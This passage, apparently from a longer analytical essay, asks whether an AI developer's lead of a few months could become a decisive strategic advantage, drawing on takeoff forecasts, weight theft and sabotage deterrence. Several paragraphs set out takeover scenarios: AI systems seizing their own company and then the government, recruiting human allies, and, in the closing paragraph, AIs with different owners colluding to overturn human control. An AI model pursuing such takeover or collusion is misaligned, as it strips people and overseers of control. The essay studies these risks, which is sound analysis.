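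| Technology moves 100 times as fast as in the industrial era (Kokotajlo) | 3.6 months | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Takeoff of a year with a fast last quarter (Bostrom's example) | over 3 months | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Takeoff of two weeks | 2 weeks | at least 10 of 12 |

GPT-4's lead was no more than two weeks short of the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range. His argument is about countries, however. The American lead over China exceeded a year in the spring of 2024 but has since been much shorter.

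The table assumes that today's leads would survive the start of a takeoff, the step that Kokotajlo withdrew. It also doesn't show how likely each takeoff is. In an older forecast, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. If takeoff happens this century, he gave about a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% for less than a year and 50% for less than three years.

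On those odds, a three-month lead has about a 10% chance of being longer than the whole takeoff. If the lead only has to cover the last quarter of the takeoff, as in Bostrom's example, the chance is about 25%. Both figures are rough, because Davidson described the odds as very much in flux and Bostrom's takeoff starts and ends at different points from Davidson's.

Aschenbrenner also wants the leading developer to be comfortably ahead so that it could stop for six months in the middle of a takeoff to make sure its AI is safe. He expects a developer with a lead of only two months to race on without any margin for safety. Since GPT-4's release in 2023, only OpenAI has held a lead of at least six months, first with GPT-4 and later with o3.

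### Turning a capability gap into power

A model that can do tasks 256 times as long doesn't make its owner 256 times as powerful. The owner still has to use the model to get money, weapons or control over other people's computers.

In 2014, Christiano thought it unlikely that a team would grow 10,000-fold. That growth would have taken a billion-dollar team to $10 trillion a year, which he described as only a modest fraction of world output. The leading developers are now much larger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would still need to grow about 150-fold to reach $10 trillion.

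A leading developer might not need to outproduce anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism improved by AI, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company. He doubts that it would fight the government. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide, he points to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Other readers objected that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could recruit allies too.

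The speed of this step depends on the method. The robot armies and billions of drones that Aschenbrenner describes would need factories, which take time to build even with good designs. Hacking could be faster because it needs no factories, and he suggests that AI with superhuman hacking ability might shut down an ordinary military by itself. A lead of months is therefore most dangerous where software alone can do the damage.

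The American nuclear monopoly suggests how much a lead of a few months might matter in a fast but not explosive takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates "a century in a decade" with the inventions of 1925 to 2025. At that pace, a 4.4-month lead equals 44 months of twentieth-century progress. The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the American atomic bomb, and the United States didn't come to dominate the world in that time. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI leader could be 44 months ahead in every technology at once, including defences against its rivals' weapons.

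#### What leads have brought so far

The leads of 2023 to 2026 have brought revenue and customers, but no laboratory is publicly known to have used its lead to coerce a government or a rival. Militaries use AI, but no public evidence shows that a model a few months ahead of an opponent's has decided a conflict. Progress in military technology as a whole has not sped up tenfold, so a three-month lead in AI has not produced a lead of years in weapons.

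Hacking ability has come closest to giving an AI developer a decisive strategic advantage. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's unreleased IM1, the main driver of the break-in at Hugging Face, show that a lead can include the means to harm others, but not that those means were anywhere near enough for domination. OpenAI was also selling a model almost as good at hacking as Mythos Preview within 16 days.

The clearest confrontation between a leading developer and a state came when the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of their release. Anthropic's place at the top of the index gave it no way to prevent the controls.

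### What rivals could do in time

Rivals have so far responded mostly by copying methods and distilling models on sale. Neither works well against a leader that stops selling its best model and publishes nothing.

A rival could close the lead by stealing the leader's model weights. In *AI 2027*, after years of infiltration, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's second-generation model in less than two hours. The theft erases OpenBrain's lead in that model, but its Chinese rival DeepCent has half as many chips and still progresses at half the pace, so OpenBrain pulls ahead again. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that weak security made it essentially trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and that losing either the weights or the algorithms could end the United States' lead.

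Governments could also act against a leader on their own territory. Bostrom expects them to nationalise any project they believe is close to a takeoff, if they notice in time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for immediate regulation only in July 2027, when the company already has too much support from the president for them to slow it down.

Rivals could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than joining a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few exceptional people working closely together. Even if a coalition succeeded, he says, it would be another project that might gain the decisive advantage.

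#### Sabotage and deterrence

A rival that can't catch up might still be able to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect other states to sabotage its project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They argue that this threat would deter any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

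AI could provide drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons or decisive cyberweapons, according to thezvi's summary of the military danger in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Rivals would want to act before the leader had any of them.

Deterrence increases the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage. A missile built decades ago can destroy a data centre however good its models are, so the leader must stay ahead long enough to build protection as well as a better AI. Aschenbrenner believes a couple of years would be enough. He argues that small drones could find and disable nuclear weapons, better sensors could locate submarines, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile.

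Deterrence works only if rivals know that a takeoff has begun, and they might find out too late. If a follower were three months behind, its backward-looking lag would look normal for the first three months of the takeoff. At ten times the current pace, the leader would gain five and a half doublings in that time. A leader that kept its models secret might not appear in the comparisons at all. Rivals would therefore have to rely on spies and on watching data centres. In *AI 2027*, China loses its last spy inside OpenBrain shortly before the decisive months.

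Sabotage may also fail. After the theft in *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has disconnected its main computing site from outside networks. The Pentagon then draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. A physical attack could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late, and the leader might count on that hesitation.

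### What the short leads count for

The record since 2023 is good reason to doubt that one developer will pull away from the rest. Neither the invention of reasoning models nor far larger budgets let the leaders pull away, and OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within eight days even after Anthropic's research appeared to speed up. This fits Christiano's argument that when someone reaches a new level, others already have something close.

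The leaders have also sold their best models soon after finishing them, as Christiano expected. They need the revenue to pay for computing power, and a leader that kept its models to itself would lose customers to its rivals. Selling early makes the 256-fold case harder to reach, because that case requires months of exclusive use.

AI might also turn out to be a more ordinary technology. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers this possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity and become rich, but his win didn't change the balance of power between countries. If AI is only as important as electricity or cars, the length of anyone's lead matters little strategically.

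A defender of the premise can accept almost all of this, because Bostrom expected gaps of only a few months to a few years and argued that a fast takeoff would make them decisive. The measurements come from a period in which people still directed most of the research. A three-month lead in that period shows how far apart the competitors would be at the start of a takeoff, but the gap could be different by the end.

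Developers' incentive to sell their models could also reverse. Most of a model's value now comes from customers, but if a model could multiply its owner's pace of research, the owner might earn more by keeping it for internal use. The record of quick releases would then be a poor predictor of future releases, because the laboratories' incentives would have changed.

The short leads are therefore strong evidence against the slower versions of the premise, which need a lead of one to three years that no laboratory has had. They are much weaker evidence about a takeoff of weeks or months, because the disagreement there is about whether the leader would speed up alone and for how long. Past gaps between releases, such as the one between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, can't settle that.

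### A state or a group as the holder

A country could hold a decisive advantage, not only a company. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* states the premise for one of today's superpowers. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubts that a smaller body such as a company could do the same.

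A state starts much further along the chain, since it already has an army, spies and the power to tax, so it would need a smaller capability gap than a company would. It could also combine its companies. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. The eight days between Anthropic and OpenAI would then hardly matter, and the relevant gaps would be the lead over China and the difference in chips.

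Selling a leading model spreads the advantage. KatjaGrace points out that copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would use them for different purposes. Leading laboratories could hold the advantage jointly only if they trusted each other, but each would have reason to fear that the others might push it out.

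The copies might also stop serving their owners. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems with different owners joining together to overturn human control, as the members of a coup might. This would not require any laboratory to have a long lead, and it might even be easier if several laboratories had equally capable systems at the same time.
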